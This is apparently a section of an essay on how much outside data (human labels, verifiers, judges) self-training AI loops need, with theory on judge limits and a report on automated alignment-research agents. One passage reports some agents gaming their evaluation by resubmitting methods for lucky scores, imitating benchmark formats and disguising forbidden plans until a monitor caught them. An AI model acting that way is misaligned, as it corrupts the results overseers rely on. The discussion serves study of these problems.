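| Human labels | Tastes of the judge that people don't share, and misread principles | Pay and time for every label, and disagreement between raters |
| Verifiers | False statements, faulty code, wrong arithmetic | Little per answer, but somebody has to build the check |
| Observed consequences | Wrong predictions about what an answer leads to | Delay, loss of privacy, sometimes the harm itself |
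| A different model as judge | Mistakes peculiar to the first judge | Usually little per verdict |
| New principles | Gaps and ambiguities in the constitution | Few words, but evidence about which words |

In the wifi example, a verifier could search the app stores and find that VeryEasyHack does not exist, but this check would not show that recommending such an app is wrong. If it were the only outside signal, training might produce an assistant that recommends hacking apps that work.

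People can supply the missing judgement, but each label adds only a little. Suppose raters are right 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed, and make independent mistakes. The 80% model should then change its answer only if three raters all disagree with it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that disagreement between raters also makes results hard to reproduce when developers have to evaluate continuously during training. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, warns that another panel of experts would produce different numbers, and that an organisation may lose access to the original experts before the next model arrives.

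AI verdicts have been cheap since at least 2023, when *JudgeLM* put the price of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or four cents each. Buying more verdicts doesn't correct the mistakes that the judges share, though the low price makes it tempting.

Data on the consequences of a model's answers can correct mistaken beliefs that people and models share. A model judge might rate refusing to discuss drug dosages as safe, and most human raters might agree. Following up with users could show that those who got no answer took more dangerous doses. But the users who got answers and those who didn't would have to be comparable, the follow-up would intrude on their privacy, and no developer should give harmful advice to test its effects.

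A new principle works best after one of the other signals has shown what is missing. In 2022, for example, over-trained models produced scolding responses, which showed what the existing principles lacked.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

AI verdicts are cheaper than human labels, so developers would like to measure a model with many verdicts and only a few labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many labels this can save. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are safe, and has n true labels and unlimited AI verdicts. A standard method averages the verdicts, then corrects this average by adding the mean of label minus verdict over the n answers that have both.

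Let r be the correlation between verdicts and true labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using such random samples can make n labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's own answers are right, r² cannot exceed 0.5. The verdicts then at best double the value of each label. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts he buys.

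Most judges save less than this. If the reviewer who is right 70% of the time marks the 80% model's answers, r² is about 0.11, and the developer still needs roughly 890 labels. Dorner and colleagues found that verdicts from 2024 models almost never doubled the labels' value, and the exceptions involved judges stronger than the model they judged.

The limit loosens if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best quadruple the value of a label. The condition also tends to fail when people compare two models of similar quality, because each model wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time. The formula still applies, so a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time, and errs equally in both directions, has a correlation of 0.5 and saves at most a quarter of the labels.

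This theorem is about measuring models, and training can get more out of a model judge's labels than measurement can. Lee and colleagues trained a good summariser with a judge that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. A developer who trains this way still needs people to check whether the training worked.

Dorner and colleagues also prove something more worrying for repeated rounds, that a frozen judge can hold a policy back once the policy has overtaken it. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions, and the policy is right on those 70 and ten others. Both give the same wrong answer on the remaining 20, so the judge approves the 90 policy answers that match its own. If the policy then corrects ten of its mistakes, it is right on 90 questions but the judge approves only 80 of its answers. The judge would penalise every further improvement too. The example is simplified,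 because real policies get some questions wrong that their judges get right.

Correcting a judge's known bias, such as a bias toward long answers, also requires human labels, because the correction helps only if people don't share that bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, and correcting for it made the best summaries harder to find.

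### How much outside data repeated training needs

Measuring a model takes a fixed number of labels, but a loop that runs for many rounds needs a supply. Recall the mixture model, in which mixing a fraction α_s of the true distribution P into the model's own multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_s. After t rounds, the initial error has shrunk by the factor

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s=0}^{t-1} (1-\alpha_s)$$

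With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this comes to 1/(t+1), so the error vanishes even though the share of outside data also tends to zero. With the squares of those fractions, it comes to (t+2)/(2t+2), so more than half the error remains however long the loop runs. Zenil and colleagues give the general rule that, as long as no fraction equals 1, the error disappears exactly when the fractions add up to infinity.

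The share of outside examples can shrink toward zero even as their number grows. The number matters because models learn from finite samples, and random error in a sample can drown out a small correction. Zenil and colleagues show that it is sufficient if the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit. In their example, round t has (t+2)² examples, of which a fraction 1/(t+2) come from outside. The opening round (t = 0) uses 2 outside examples out of 4, and the 99th uses 100 out of 10,000. By then the loop has used 5,049 outside examples out of 338,349, or about 1.5%.

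The mixture model is optimistic in assuming that outside examples come from the true distribution. If the examples are human comparisons, P is the judgement of the people who made them, and the loop approaches that judgement, including its faults.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the share of real data must stay constant. Their upper bound on the error after i rounds contains the factor (1−(1−α)^i)/α, where α is the share of real data in each round. If α is 10%, the factor never exceeds 10, but at 0.1% it reaches 95 after 100 rounds. However, they compare runs that each have a constant share, not runs in which the share falls over time. They also reuse one fixed set of real data, which limits the outside information to what that set contains. And a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error.

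A constant share also appears in Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*. An entropy reservoir is a varied distribution R that the developer mixes into each round's training data with weight λ_t. If the model learns the mixture exactly, its entropy after the round satisfies

$$H(P_{t+1}) \ge \lambda_t\, H(R)$$

because a mixture has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of its parts. With a weight of 0.1 and a reservoir of 10 bits, the model keeps at least one bit. If the weight never falls below some positive minimum, the model's variety cannot disappear.

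This doesn't conflict with the mixture model. Chen proves that a constant share is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and the accompanying theorem about decline covers only loops with no reservoir. Chen also keeps the sample size fixed, so as the share shrinks, the number of outside examples per round falls and the condition given by Zenil and colleagues fails too. The paper claims that collapse is inevitable as the share tends to zero, but its theorems don't establish this.

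The reservoir result also concerns variety rather than truth, so even coin tosses would qualify as a reservoir. If coin tosses supply 10% of the labels for the 80% model, its answers stay varied but its accuracy falls to 77%. Chen repeatedly trained a small language model on its own samples. The text kept some of its variety, but the model became far worse at predicting real text. Mixing in 10% real data largely prevented both the loss of variety and the decline in prediction. To protect a constitutional loop, the developer therefore needs outside examples that are informative as well as varied.

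### Automated researchers with outside tests

Anthropic has studied how much AI can do when people supply the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The rules forbade copying from a stronger model or training on benchmark data. About 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers, as constitutional AI does.

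The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the possible improvement the method had achieved, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as half. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

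For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

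The agents' main guidance came from outside the model they were training, through benchmarks that people had chosen and validated. Some benchmarks had fixed scoring rules, while others used a language model to grade answers. Petri is also automated, so it and the model-graded benchmarks could miss the same problems the agents missed. The hidden benchmark was a cleaner check, although the researchers also used it to choose which methods to test further. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

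Choosing one method out of 150 conveys at most about 7.2 bits. The agents learned more than that from the scores along the way, and some of their training data came from outside. Still, the guidance looks small relative to its effect. This supports the view that a model already contains much of what it needs to behave better, and that a little outside information about which behaviour to bring out can improve it substantially.

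A further test came closer to a model improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Petri scores were both the target and the final measure, so the result may not extend to faults that Petri does not detect.

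Agents sometimes try to cheat even on good tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score, but some agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title limits the claim to well-characterised failures, for which somebody has already worked out what counts as failing.

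### Why no verifier settles a question of values

Many questions about values have no such benchmark, and some could not have one. Unlike a proof checker, a human rater can be swayed by a reassuring tone, and a policy trained on that rater's ratings will learn to use it. Adding raters removes their independent mistakes but not any they share. The 93% accuracy with ten reviewers depended on their mistakes being independent and on each question having a right answer.

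Part of a question about values may still be checkable. In the drugs example, a medical reference can show whether a stated dose is dangerous, and a study of users might show whether frank advice reduces harm. Even if both support frankness, some people will still object that an assistant should not help anyone take drugs, and neither source provides a way to decide how much weight their objection deserves.

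If a representative panel settles that remaining question, as Coyne proposes, its decision creates the target X rather than providing evidence about one that already existed. Information theory applies only after that, when the developer asks how closely the model follows the target.

Someone who believes in moral truth, or in what people would agree on after long reflection, can reply that the target already exists and ordinary labels are noisy evidence about it. If so, values differ from proofs mainly in how good the evidence is and how hard it is to get. But nobody can look up the result of that reflection to check whether today's labels tend to agree or disagree with it. A developer who compares a judge with people's ratings learns how well it predicts those ratings, but needs a further argument to call better prediction moral improvement.

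### An experiment that would separate the views

Bai and colleagues ran one round with a frozen judge, while Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of self-training with a retrained judge. Neither group systematically varied the amount of human labelling, so their results fit more than one view of how much is needed. An experiment could combine the two designs and add human judgements in controlled amounts.

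The experiment would start from an open pre-trained model whose training text contains as few chatbot answers as possible. The researchers would use trial runs on a different model to fix the constitution, the prompts, the KL penalty and the number of rounds beforehand, since any change made after seeing the results would bring in outside information. Twenty rounds seems sensible. In the simplest loop that *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes, accuracy peaked at round 4 and had fallen well below that peak by round 15, so an experiment of only a few rounds could miss the decline.

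Half of the runs would keep the AI judge frozen, and half would use the latest policy as the judge. Each half would include runs with no human labels, runs with 2,000 human comparisons of the policy's answers, and runs with 20,000. The labelled runs would receive their labels either all in the first round or spread evenly over all twenty rounds. This makes ten conditions, or 30 runs with three random seeds per condition. If the same number of labels helped more when spread out, this would suggest that a signal has to be updated as the model's mistakes change.

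Two further controls would be worth running. One is a single long round with the frozen judge and a lower penalty, because in the ideal case repeated rounds with fixed scores achieve no more than this. The other repeats the labelled runs with the human verdicts shuffled, so that the model gets the same answers and the same amount of training without people's judgement. The current judge would also re-score a set of saved answers in every round to reveal any drift in its scores.

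Two separately recruited panels would compare answers from different runs without knowing which run or round each came from. No panelist would see the constitution or have supplied training labels. The panels would judge answers to ordinary requests as well as moral dilemmas, and the researchers would add factual questions with known answers to check whether the model had become more agreeable but less accurate.

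This would take a lot of comparisons. Suppose an ideal rater would prefer one model's answers 60% of the time, but real raters recognise the better answer only 63% of the time. They would then prefer that model's answers 52.6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2,900 comparisons for each pair of models. At three minutes per comparison, that comes to 145 hours.

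The views predict different results:

| View | Runs without human labels | Retrained judge compared with frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| A closed loop only loses information | No lasting improvement | No better, and probably worse because of drift |
| Self-training draws out what the model holds, up to a ceiling | Improvement that levels off, with one long round doing about as well | About the same final level |
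| Repeated rounds compound | Improvement that continues beyond what one long round achieves | Higher final level, and more accurate on fresh human comparisons |

The top row describes the strong pessimistic view, which goes further than the data processing inequality. All three views allow human labels to help, so the useful measurement is how much the final level rises with the number of labels. If 2,000 labels helped nearly as much as 20,000, people would mostly have been telling the model which of its existing values to use. If the gains kept growing with more labels, the model probably lacked information that the labels supplied.

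Some outcomes would remain ambiguous. A retrained judge that was still improving after twenty rounds might level off at the thirtieth. One panel might also prefer the later model's frank advice about drugs while the other prefers the earlier model's refusals. More labels would measure that disagreement more precisely, but they wouldn't show which panel the model should follow.
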